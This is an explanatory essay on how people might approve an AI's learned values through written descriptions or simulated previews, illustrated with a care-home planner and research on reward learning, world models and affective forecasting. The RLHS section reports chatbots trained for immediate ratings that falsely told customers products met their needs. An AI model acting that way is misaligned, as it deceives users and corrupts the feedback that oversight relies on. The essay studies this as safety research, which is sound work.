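# Experiential previews and descriptions as ways to approve an AI's learned values

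## What it means to approve an AI's learned values

In writing about advanced AI, ratification is human approval or rejection of what an AI will pursue, or of the outcome it would bring about, before it acts. This matters because developers mostly do not write an AI's goals themselves. They have the system infer those goals from human judgements, which it can do wrongly. An AI's value specification is whatever encodes what it is to pursue. It may be a written document, a procedure for working out what people want, or a learned reward model, which is a program that scores possible behaviour so that training can push the AI towards high scores.

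The person who gives the verdict, the judge, can base it on a description of the outcome or on a simulation that lets them experience it. Researchers have hardly tested either method on real AI value specifications, so most of the evidence on which one to trust comes from psychology, medicine, public policy and philosophy.

Care in old age is a good test case. Suppose a developer builds an AI to plan such care, and the AI uses thousands of choices by residents and their families to learn how people want to live when they are old. Safety, company and independence often compete. For example, locking the front door prevents residents from falling on the ice but also stops them from taking a morning walk. Before the AI runs any real home, a judge must approve or reject the balance it has learned. The judge first either reads a page about life in such a home or lives a simulated week there as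 a resident.

### How a specification can fit every answer and still be wrong

A common way to learn values is by comparison. A person looks at two courses of events and picks the better one, many times over, and an algorithm searches for scores that would explain the picks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives the usual assumption about how picks relate to values:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

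G(s) is the return, the total reward that the person's true values give to the course of events s. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 1, the person has a 73% chance of picking the better option if its return is one point higher, and a 95% chance if it is three points higher. The algorithm uses this relationship in reverse to infer how much better people think s is from how often they choose s over s′.

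Comparisons can't fully determine a reward function, because they fix only the differences in total reward, and many reward functions can produce the same totals. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves, and found that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If two reward functions give every possible course of events the same total, an AI pursuing either one will do the same thing. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the feedback covers only some of the possibilities, as real feedback always does, and the AI creates a situation outside them.

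Suppose each good is scored from 0 to 10, and safety and company had equal scores in every care home people compared, because the safe homes were the ones with plenty of staff. One specification counts safety double and ignores company, another counts company double and ignores safety, and both count independence once. A home with 6 for safety, 6 for company and 5 for independence gets 17 under both specifications. They also agree on every other home in the data, so more data of that kind couldn't distinguish them. Now the AI designs a home with sensors in every room and hardly any staff, which scores 10 for safety, 1 for company and 3 for independence. The safety specification gives this home 23, and an AI following it would build it, but the company specification gives it 5.

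The formula itself may also be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with inferring values from behaviour, which always requires a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. The real relation is far too complicated for a simple model, so the model will be off and the inferences may be unsound. For example, a resident who rings for a nurse eleven times a day may be ill, frightened or wanting someone to talk to. An algorithm that treats every ring as a medical request will infer that the resident cares a great deal about medicine, even if they rang for company.

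Measurements on working reward models suggest that the errors are large. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models with human majorities on features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness, and found that they disagreed in 39.4% of evaluations. The models favoured structured answers 89.5% of the time. One would expect such models to make errors on these features, so the rate of disagreement on ordinary answers may well be lower.

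A reward model's preferences can depend on the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They compared how the models ranked possible answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words of agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d, a standard measure of the gap between two groups, was 0.40 to 0.43). In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma model's top answers were variants of "Love" and the Llama model's were variants of "Freedom". When the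 team trained its own reward models on identical data, the difference appeared again and was hard to remove.

Agency and communion are closely related to independence and company. Two developers could therefore collect the same answers from the same families and build care planners that lean in opposite directions, one toward independence and the other toward company. The lean might be smaller in a full care plan than in one-word answers. If it persists, more feedback of the same kind is a poor remedy, and somebody has to examine what the specification would do.

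### The Last Judge and the oracle

The proposal that one person should preview the outcome comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to start from what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown wiser together. This specifies the AI's values through a procedure, and the programmers could not know beforehand where it would lead. They might therefore appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to peek at the predicted outcome and "return one bit of information, 1 or 0".

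The judge's answer is deliberately limited to one bit, a yes or no, because a judge who could ask for changes would be designing the future to taste. Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After a no, the programmers could try a different procedure, but he suggested about three tries. Choosing among three candidates already gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and a team that goes through sixteen has misunderstood the problem.

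Yudkowsky left the question of whether the judge was necessary to a future theory of safe AI. He thought the check would be hard to set up safely, and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future at all. He also described one case the judge might face. If infants' wishes were extrapolated on their own, the infants might never become human adults, and a later civilisation might defend this with sophisticated moral philosophy. The judge would see the bereft parents, read the defence, and have to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky did not expect this case to arise, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get ten right answers.

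A later wiki page by Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, puts the dilemma in terms of ancient Greeks who build such an AI. If they peek, they see a future without glorious deaths in battle, and the temptation is to override it. If they virtuously refuse to peek, they miss a bug, and the AI turns their world into paperclips. The suggested compromise is again a single person with a 1 or a 0, and no other information reaches the programmers after a 0. (The page offers a room rigged with explosives as one way of arranging this.)

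Critics doubt how much safety the judge adds. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a LessWrong essay, mainly discusses a variant in which the judge is a computed, idealised version of a person, but several of its concerns also apply to a living judge. Reckless people may remove the check. Careful people in a race with a dangerous rival may disable it after repeated refusals because they reasonably but mistakenly guess that it is broken. And a team may launch an AI it would otherwise have held back because it overestimates how much the check protects against.

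The term "ratification" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a more elaborate inspection in 2014. People would first build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what would happen if they switched on a much freer AI that acts in the world by itself. The oracle could show pictures of the future, give statistics on how many sentient beings would exist and their average, best and worst levels of well-being, and provide intimate biographies of a few randomly chosen inhabitants. It could also point out matters the operator had not thought to ask about. Bostrom concluded that it would be prudent to look at such a preview, and that the reviewer should have a simple veto that could be used only a few times before the whole project ended.

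The oracle check's greatest weakness is that a summary of the future has to leave out nearly everything. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that an AI that is wrong about people's values and cannot tell where cannot pick out the facts that would alarm them. Its summary helps only when the AI has identified a feature as possibly objectionable but is unsure whether people would mind it. For example, an AI that has learned to give companionship no weight has no reason to mention, on its one page about the care home, that residents go days without a conversation.

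A separate oracle might not share the planner's mistake, and a judge can ask how many visitors come. But the judge has to think of the question, and somebody has to trust the oracle. Bostrom also saw this regress, noting that a tool able to check any answer from any oracle would have to be another superintelligent oracle.

### Description, preview and testimony

Bostrom called this sort of facility a preview, and the reading guide explains "preview functionality" as an AI describing what it will do before doing it. Everything on his list is a description, meaning an account of an outcome that the judge takes in from outside, usually as words, figures or charts. The word "preview" is better kept for a simulated or staged version of the outcome that the judge experiences in the first person.

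For the care home, a description might state that staff look in every two hours, that residents may go out with an escort, and that the average resident has two visitors a week. A preview would be the simulated week, with the two-hourly knock on the door and the wait for the escort. There is also testimony, which reaches the judge in words, as a description does, but comes from someone who has already lived the outcome or something close to it, such as a man who has spent two years in a similarly run home. Care home residents can be interviewed, but no one can yet give testimony about a world remade by a superintelligent AI, because no one has lived in one.

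The sensor-filled home illustrates the intuitive case for previews. Someone reading the page that describes it would see excellent safety figures and might approve, but a judge living there would notice within a few days that nobody had stopped to talk.

### Finding faults and giving consent

Approving an AI's learned values can serve two easily confused aims. One is to check whether the AI has got people's values right, and the other is to give its mandate legitimacy, so that those who live under it have reason to accept its authority. The best judge of whether the values are right is whoever makes the fewest mistakes, so a geriatric nurse who will never live in a care home may find faults better than any resident. But the nurse can't give the mandate legitimacy on the residents' behalf, because they have a claim to be asked even if they spot fewer faults.

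Seeing the outcome in advance helps people find faults in it, but can also make them less likely to agree to it. Bostrom worried that opposing factions might accept a fair procedure while each expects it to prove them right, then refuse once they could see the result. Yudkowsky's wiki page gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. They can still agree to let experiment and probability theory settle the question, and they agree more easily before the answer is in. Similarly, families might all agree to an AI that follows what residents turn out to want, then disagree when they read that it lets people with early dementia walk to the shops alone.

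Still, consent means little when nobody has examined what they are consenting to, and even less when it rests on a false picture. A family that said yes to the sensor home because the home's page left out the silence has not really agreed to the silence. So the accuracy of the verdict also matters for legitimacy, although accuracy alone is not enough.

### Approval as a test

If accuracy is the aim, one can evaluate approval by its error rates, like a medical test. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) takes a related approach, studying how to build a short, efficient test of whether an artificial agent shares a person's values. It proves conditions under which such a test suffices for a rational agent. When people cannot write their values down and can only answer questions about their preferences, it constructs an approximate test from their answers. It leaves a full user study to future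 work. Its test examines the agent's values directly, whereas in a ratification the test is a judge's yes or no.

Suppose that of 100 candidate specifications for the care planner, 60 are sound, meaning they match what people really value regardless of the judge's verdict, and 40 are faulty. Nobody running a real ratification would know these numbers; they are invented to show how the parts interact. In this example, judges who read descriptions approve 90% of the sound specifications (54) and 40% of the faulty ones (16). Those 16 are false approvals. Of the 70 specifications approved, 54 are sound, or 77%.

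If previews cut the false approval rate to 20% and change nothing else, judges approve eight faulty specifications, and the sound share of those approved rises to 54 out of 62, or 87%. That is the hoped-for result, but previews might also change how often judges approve sound specifications. The table includes two less welcome possibilities. In one, the preview is so pleasant that judges approve more of everything. In the other, it is so unfamiliar that they reject many sound specifications as well as faulty ones.

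| Method (invented figures) | Sound, approved | Faulty, approved | Sound share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 77% |
| Preview that exposes faults | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 87% |
| Preview that charms the judge | 60 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 71% |
| Preview that unsettles the judge | 36 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 82% |

With the charming preview, people never reject a sound specification, but their approval is less trustworthy than approval based on a written description. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an approved specification is sound equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the approval rate for sound specifications to the approval rate for faulty ones. The prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Descriptions multiply them by 90/40, or 2.25, and fault-exposing previews by 90/20, or 4.5. A preview built to win approval would raise the approval rate most for faulty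 specifications, which would lower the ratio.

The reliability of an approval depends as much on how often the learning process produces sound values as on the test. If only 10 of the 100 candidates were sound, a yes would be right 20% of the time after a description and 33% of the time after the better preview, so most approvals would be wrong either way.

The same arithmetic explains why both Yudkowsky and Bostrom limited the number of retries. Suppose a team's methods produce only faulty specifications, and a new, independent judge reviews each attempt. With a false approval rate of 40%, the chance that at least one of three attempts is approved is 78%. At 20%, it is still 49%. After sixteen attempts at the 40% rate, at least one approval is practically certain. Yudkowsky warns on his wiki page that after a dozen tries, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose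 remaining flaws were all hidden.

For the care planner, the question is whether a simulated week as a resident would reduce the false approvals from 16 towards 8 without also preventing many of the 54 sound ones.

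## How an outcome is turned into something a person can live through

Nobody can experience a value specification directly. To stage the simulated week in the care home, a developer has to work out what the planner would do, forecast the effects on residents and staff, choose which hours to stage, and render those hours as rooms, sounds and people. The judge then gives a verdict. A mistake at any step can hide a fault in the specification or make a sound specification look faulty.

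| Step | A possible error in the care home | Does a description share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | The planner gives company no weight | Yes, and this is the fault the judge should find |
| Behaviour | The planner staffs the simulated home well but would cut staff in a real one | Yes |
| Predicted consequences | The forecast assumes that relatives will visit more when staff visit less, and they don't | Yes |
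| Choice of episodes | The preview includes the Friday concert and skips Sunday afternoon | In another form, because a writer also chooses which facts to include |
| Rendering | The simulated nurse has more patience than any real nurse | Partly, because wording can flatter too |
| Verdict | The judge enjoys the novelty of the simulation and overlooks the routine | No, though readers make mistakes of their own |

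The first three steps are the same for both methods, so a preview can improve on a description only through the choice of episodes, the rendering and the judge's reaction. If the forecast wrongly predicts many visitors to the home, the description will give too high a number and the preview will show too many people at the door during the simulated week. The judge may find the mistake harder to doubt in the preview, having met the visitors.

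The chain is also long. In the invented figures for the care planner, the better preview let through 20% of faulty specifications, so judges caught 80%. To be caught, a fault has to stay visible through the five steps that follow the specification. If each step preserved it equally often and independently, each would have to do so about 96% of the time, because 0.956 to the fifth power is 0.80. (Judges sometimes reject a faulty specification for the wrong reason, which loosens the requirement a little.)

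### Forecasting the consequences

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate an AI's answers and training pushes the AI towards answers that rate well. People usually rate an answer before they have seen its consequences, so the rating depends on their forecast of them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards an AI for making people too optimistic. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a program simulates what the person would do after hearing the advice and what would result. The evaluator learns this outcome before giving feedback.

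The argument depends on a difference between two averages. Let EU(s, z) be a person's expected utility when the world is in state s and the conversation has left them in mental state z.

Foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b is what the person believes about the world after the conversation, which the AI's words have helped to shape. P is the forecast of a world model, a program that simulates how a situation develops, and w is that program's internal state. The developer can keep w separate from the conversation, so that nothing the AI tells the person affects the world model. The world model may still be wrong, but the AI can't get a better rating by making it more wrong. A care planner that produced its own preview would lack this separation.

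Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise customers. In the shopping version, a customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and faced three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Buying nothing earned a true utility of 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement earned −1. Buying a suitable product earned a utility equal to the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and the team collected 11,000 comparisons for each task.

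When the AI evaluators gave their ratings immediately, training raised a small chatbot's average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot told customers that products met their requirement when they did not. Training with hindsight produced a lower average rating of 0.41 but a higher true utility of 0.18. When the chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately, true utility still reached 0.12.

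The team then recruited 200 people online. Half consulted a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half consulted one trained with hindsight. They rated the service once after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| Training of the chatbot | Rating on the spot (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret |
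|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight simulation | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

At the time, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one was harming them. For ratification, this is a reason to be wary of asking judges how they feel about a plan before they know where it leads. The result does not favour previews over descriptions, because participants only read a sentence about whether the television had 8K resolution and did not watch it. A written description with an honest forecast would help a judge in the same way. The outcome was also a yes-or-no fact about a single requirement, whereas a care home involves many competing goods.

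One failure in the study would also affect previews. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and the racks did adjust, so learning the outcome would have given the customer no reason to complain. The purchase scored 0.81 on the study's measure, when a score of 1 was possible. A judge who spends a pleasant week in the planner's home is in the same position, because nothing in that week reveals the better home that the planner passed over.

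Liang and colleagues also prove how much a limited look ahead can miss. Suppose evaluators see steps 0 to N, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward for a step lies between r_min and r_max. Then the unseen steps can change the comparison between two courses of action by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

The bound shrinks quickly as N grows, but it is still large after a week. If a day in care is worth between 0 and 1, and each day counts 99% as much as the day before, the whole future is worth at most 100. The unseen part could still change the comparison by up to 93 points after seven days, and by fewer than three after a year. This is the worst case. If most days in the home are alike, a person would learn far more from a week than the bound suggests.

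### Choosing what to show

A home with thirty residents produces 720 resident-hours a day, and a judge can live through only a few of them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early algorithm for choosing which episodes to show, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). Its purpose was to teach an AI a reward model, but the user inspected hypothetical behaviour before the AI did anything, which is close to ratification.

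The motivating example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will hit several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to cause a death would agree about most trains, because usually one of the tracks is empty. Labels on ordinary cases therefore can't show which of the two people supplied them, so the algorithm has to generate the unusual case, with people on both tracks, and request a label for it.

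ReQueST starts with a model of what can happen. An agent first acts at random in a training environment, and the algorithm records the resulting trajectories. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to s_T. From these records the algorithm learns how likely any trajectory is:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p(s_T | s_(T−1), a_(T−1))

The first factor covers how an episode begins, and each later factor covers how an action changes the situation. For images, the algorithm also learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers, which makes searching for new pictures easier.

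The reward model is a group of neural networks, four in the experiments. For every change from one state to the next, each network estimates the probabilities that a user would call it good, neutral or unsafe. The algorithm averages the networks' estimates and multiplies each averaged probability by a fixed reward for that class. In one task, the rewards were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe.

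To find an episode worth asking about, ReQueST searches for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

J is an acquisition function, a measure of how useful the user's answer would be. The second term favours realistic episodes, and the number λ sets how much realism counts. The algorithm runs the search with four different versions of J:

- J_u looks for disagreement. It is high where the networks give different answers, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between each network's estimate and the group's mean.
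- J₊ is the total predicted reward, so the user sees what the reward model currently rates best. If some of it is bad, the user can correct it before an agent pursues it.
- J₋ is the same total with the sign reversed. It brings up what the model rates worst and supplies examples of danger that ordinary data lacks.
- J_n looks for novelty, meaning distance from every trajectory the user has already labelled.

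The user labels each step of the four resulting episodes, and the algorithm retrains the networks on all the labels so far. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with what the model rates best and worst, and also finds it hard to judge the cases the model is uncertain about. An agent uses the learned rewards to plan its actions only after the cycle ends.

Reddy and colleagues tried this in three settings. The most instructive was a flat map with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the test. In the comparison methods, users labelled only what an agent did during training, and the agent never came across the trap. The resulting agents failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST could show the user any point on the map, so the user labelled the trap without any agent entering it. The final reward model detected every unsafe state, and the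 agent never visited one.

On the map, the reward model also made a small error of the kind that ratification should catch. The first examples of good behaviour lay above and to the right of the start, so the model extrapolated that going even further up and right, past the goal, was better still. J₊ therefore selected points in the far corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before an agent could act on it.

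The second setting was recognising handwritten digits, with 5 to 9 in training and 0 to 4 in the test. The third was a car-racing video game, where dropping J₋ hurt performance most because cars rarely leave the road unless someone looks for such cases. In all three settings, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the comparison methods. But on the map and the digits, it did about as well as the simpler methods or worse when the test resembled the training.

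The right amount of realism depended on the task. Finding the trap on the map required searching without regard to realism. In the racing game, unrealistic episodes became hard to interpret, and the best results came from showing only episodes that were possible under the learned model. A designer of care home previews would face the same choice. A week of ordinary days is easy to understand but may not reveal any difference between two specifications. A week with a fire, a flood and an epidemic would reveal the differences, but the judge would learn little about living there.

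No people took part in these experiments. Simulated users labelled every step according to the true reward, which no human judge can do. Reddy and colleagues themselves doubted that users could assess long-running tasks such as managing public transport or a sequence of drug treatments, and running a care home is surely another such task.

### If the AI does not know what it has missed

Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, objected to his oracle because an AI can't point out what it doesn't know it has missed. Her objection applies equally to choosing scenes for a preview. She made an exception only for a narrow range of ability in which the AI can still tell where the gaps in its knowledge are.

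ReQueST's search for disagreement works inside that range. The two care specifications described earlier gave the same score to every home in the data but scored the sensor-filled home 23 and 5. If both belong to the group of models, J_u will find the sensor-filled home quickly because their scores for it differ so much, and the AI does not need to know which specification is right.

Outside the range, the same search fails in the way Grace feared. Suppose two networks assess an afternoon in which nobody speaks to a resident. If one gives a 90% chance that people would call it good and a 10% chance that they would call it unsafe, and the other gives the reverse, the disagreement score is 0.37. If both give a 90% chance of good, the score is 0, so a search for uncertainty would miss the afternoon even though both networks could be equally wrong about silence. As the first section described,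 reward models built on the same language model tend to share biases, so networks with a common origin may well agree on a mistake.

J₊ avoids this problem by showing the judge whatever the AI rates highest. The AI does not have to be uncertain, and no one has to guess what people will dislike. A planner that has learned to ignore companionship will rate the sensor home near the top, so the judge will experience its silence in the preview. This catches the most dangerous kind of error, because an AI will try to bring about the outcomes it rates highest.

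The method can reveal the silence only if the simulation includes it. If the trajectory model tracks falls, medicines and locked doors but not conversations, the simulated afternoon can't show whether anyone talked, and no search will find the silence. Neither of Reddy and colleagues' experiments required the algorithm to generate something its model couldn't represent. In the digit experiment, the labelled examples covered only 5 to 9, but the image generator had been trained on all ten digits, so it could already draw the ones the user had not yet labelled. In the map experiment, they wrote the rules of movement by hand.

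J₊ is also weak at finding goods that the AI undervalues but doesn't destroy. Suppose the planner's favourite home has adequate company, while a slightly less safe home has a choir, a garden and grandchildren running in and out. The judge sees only the first home, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Showing the judge homes that the planner rated lower would help, but someone would have to think to ask for them.

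Grace's objection is therefore strong against an AI that picks scenes by predicting what will alarm people, but weaker against one that stages its preferred outcome in detail and lets the judge notice what is wrong. The second AI doesn't need to fully understand human values, but it does need a very good model of the world, and the judge needs enough time to look around. Even then, the hours shown may not include rare events.

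### How far world models have come

An interactive world model generates video moment by moment and responds as the user moves and looks around. It is the most obvious technology for rendering a preview because a developer can produce a new scene from a short text or a picture without building it by hand.

The best-known series comes from Google DeepMind, which presented Genie 3 in August 2025. In January 2026, subscribers to Google's top AI plan in the United States could try it, as Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) announced in *Project Genie*. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* web page lists Genie 3's limits. It supports a few minutes of continuous interaction and retains changes for up to a minute, so a resident who left a cup on the windowsill before lunch might not find it there afterwards. It cannot reproduce real places perfectly, and text is often legible only if the user included it in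 the prompt.

Genie 4 followed in October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a model with sound, more advanced physics, more natural human movement, and steering by Google's Gemini models. Only selected testers have access (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*), and longer sessions still produce noticeable visual errors (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs*).

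Other systems run for much longer. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) shows an uninterrupted hour, and *LongForcing* (2026) samples sessions of up to 24 hours, a seventh of a simulated week. Both demonstrations are qualitative. They show that the systems can keep generating a picture for that long, but they don't measure how much of the simulated world stays correct.

Long previews are hard to generate because each new frame builds on earlier ones, including their mistakes. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, calls these compounding errors. Even without compounding, small error rates add up over a long stay. If each minute had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a visible break, a 16-hour day would have a 38% chance of passing without one, and a week of such days about a 0.1% chance. Breaks make a preview harder to judge, because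 when a corridor changes shape, the judge has to decide whether residents would really get lost there or whether the software made an error.

The most detailed measurements cover one to three minutes. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 world models on 300 tasks. In each task the user walked and turned through a scene, and in half of them the user returned to places seen earlier. The benchmark measured picture quality frame by frame and used checklists written for each scene to assess how the scene behaved. Physical causality covers things like gravity, collisions and solid walls. Evolution consistency covers changes that should continue by themselves, such as drifting, flowing or melting. All scores in the table are rounded and run from 0 to 100, but the picture scores come from a different instrument, so scores are best compared between models within a column.

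| World model | Picture quality | Physical causality | Evolution consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 65 | 67 | 22 |
| DreamX-World | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Yume-1.5 | 68 | 24 | 12 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 65 | 8 | 1 |

Genie 3 and Matrix-Game 3.0 produce equally good pictures, but Genie 3 has the best score for physical causality among the 12 models and Matrix-Game 3.0 has nearly the worst. Genie 3 ran for at most 60 seconds, so it had less time to go wrong. Ten of the 12 models scored between 60 and 70 for picture quality, but eight scored below 20 for evolution consistency, where the highest score was DreamX-World's 36. These differences are probably real, because three people who rated a sample of the videos ranked the ten open models in almost the same order as the automatic scores did.

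Memory varied just as widely. Two models, Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0, kept the main subject's appearance equally stable from frame to frame. But when the user returned to a place, its similarity to the first view scored 80 for Lyra 2.0 and only 25 for Matrix-Game 2.0, a difference that a judge who only walked forwards might not notice.

Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,000 tests lasting 10 to 60 seconds. No model was reliable on all four of command-following, picture stability, physics and memory. Memory deteriorated most sharply as sessions grew longer, and some models let the user walk through solid obstacles.

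These abilities have developed in an unfortunate order for ratification. Judges can see at once whether a picture is sharp, so picture quality would persuade them to trust a preview. But the faults that matter in care mostly develop slowly, as when a resident stops going to meals, a friendship fades, or a night nurse becomes impatient. If a model has trouble keeping ice melting for three minutes, there is little reason to trust it to show how a resident's loneliness develops over a winter.

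### Simulated residents and staff

A care home preview also needs people. Google DeepMind lists accurately simulating how several independent characters interact in a shared world as an unsolved problem for Genie 3. A developer could instead have language models play the residents, nurses and relatives, each responding to the others, and use the world model only to draw them. The forecast would then depend on how accurately each character represents a real person. Whether such characters could themselves be harmed is a separate question.

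Evidence suggests that how well a single character performs depends on what it has to get right. In the chatbot study, Liang and colleagues compared their AI customer with people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The AI chose the same store as most participants every time, and its actions matched the participants' actions in 95% of cases. However, the task was simple, and everyone knew what the customer wanted.

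Simulated users do less well when they have to work out a particular person's reasons. *TellOnce* (2026), a paper on teaching coding agents through corrections, tested them on records from five AI researchers at work. Across 357 moments when a researcher corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction 66.8% of the time. A simulated resident with the same success rate would misread or miss about one reason in three. If the real resident minded eating alone but the simulated one complained about the soup, the simulation would lead the judge to approve a home with better soup.

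Developers can improve such characters by checking them against the people they represent. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a method that starts from a real conversation and a written profile of the user. Several language models act out the conversation from the profile, a judge model notes where the simulated user differs from the real one, and another model rewrites the profile to reduce the differences. These steps are then repeated. The method works for conversations that have already happened, but no transcript exists for a future care home. Simulating a group is also harder, because one resident's wrong reaction changes what all the others respond to.

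A preview can therefore look realistic, with believable people, and still predict the wrong outcome. Suppose the planner's rota leaves the cleaner four minutes per room. A world model trained on ordinary video might still show the cleaner sitting down for a chat, because cleaners in videos often do. The judge would then approve the home partly because of a conversation that the rota makes impossible. Telling the judge in a plain sentence that cleaners have four minutes per room would have worked better.

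To catch this kind of error, a developer can build a preview of a home that already exists and compare the number of visits, falls and conversations in the preview with the real numbers. If the simulated residents talk to someone nine times a day and the real ones only twice, the preview is not ready to show to a judge, even if it looks good.

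## How people misjudge futures they have only read about

A judge who reads that cleaners have four minutes per room learns a fact about the home but still has to work out what living there would be like. Psychologists call this affective forecasting, which means predicting how one will feel in a future situation. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert's review *Affective Forecasting* divides a forecast into four predictions: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong they will be and how long they will last.

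People usually predict correctly whether an experience will feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025). Hardly anyone expects to enjoy being unable to leave a building. People have more trouble predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last, which determine whether a locked door is a minor drawback worth accepting for safety or a reason to reject the home.

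### From a page to a forecast

A forecast takes roughly three steps. The reader imagines the event, notices how the image makes them feel now, and adjusts that feeling for how the real event will differ. Suppose the page states that the front door is locked after six. The reader pictures standing there in a coat, feels indignant, and then adjusts for being 85 by then, for the weather often being cold, and for getting used to the locked door.

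People reading about a future may picture the wrong event. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) point out in *Immune Neglect* that "going blind" can mean losing one's sight slowly because of a congenital defect or suddenly while rescuing a child from a fire. People often forget that they have pictured only one of the possibilities. Similarly, "moving into a home" might mean an ambulance ride after a broken hip or a planned move to a room near one's daughter. This mistake can lead people to approve a future they should reject or reject one they should approve, and a more detailed description makes it less likely.

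The correction also tends to be too small. Someone predicting how they would feel a week after being fired may start by imagining their feelings at the moment they see the notice, then adjust for the week. Gilbert and colleagues cite experiments in several fields in which people adjusted too little. Because feelings are usually strongest at the start, the reader expects them to last longer than they do. The tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings is called the impact bias. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of people who overestimate the pleasure of a new car and might be better off spending the money on something else.

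Readers who exaggerate all the effects of a future by the same factor can still judge it correctly, but exaggerating some effects more than others can reverse their verdict. Suppose a home would add 3 points to a resident's well-being through company and take away 2 through lost independence. A reader who doubles both numbers expects a net gain of 2 instead of 1 and still approves. If the reader doubles only the loss, they expect to end up 1 point worse off and reject a good home.

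### Forgetting the rest of the day

Focalism is the tendency to think about one event and forget everything else that will be going on. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues studied it in college football fans (*Focalism*, 2000). A month or two before a game between two Virginia universities, 88 fans predicted how happy they would be in the days after a win and after a loss. About half first filled in an imagined diary for a day just after the game, estimating how many hours they would spend on classes, studying, meals and friends. These fans expected to think about the game less than the others did, and expected the result to have less effect on their happiness over the next three days.

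The diary group was probably closer to the truth. In a second study, of 263 fans, happiness on the Monday or Tuesday after a game hardly depended on the result. Some fans also listed what they had been thinking about that day, and only three of their 283 answers mentioned the game.

A third study compared how happy 27 fans expected to be after a win with how happy they were the day after their team won. Fans who had not done the diary exercise had predicted they would be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale, but they were 0.14 points below it. The diary group had predicted 0.08 points above and were 0.54 below. The diary group's error was smaller, at 0.62 points instead of 1.57, but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10).

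David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman independently described much the same error, which they called the focusing illusion. In their 1998 study, students in the Midwest and in southern California were about equally satisfied with their lives, yet both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. The climate comes to mind easily when people compare the two regions, but it is a small part of daily life.

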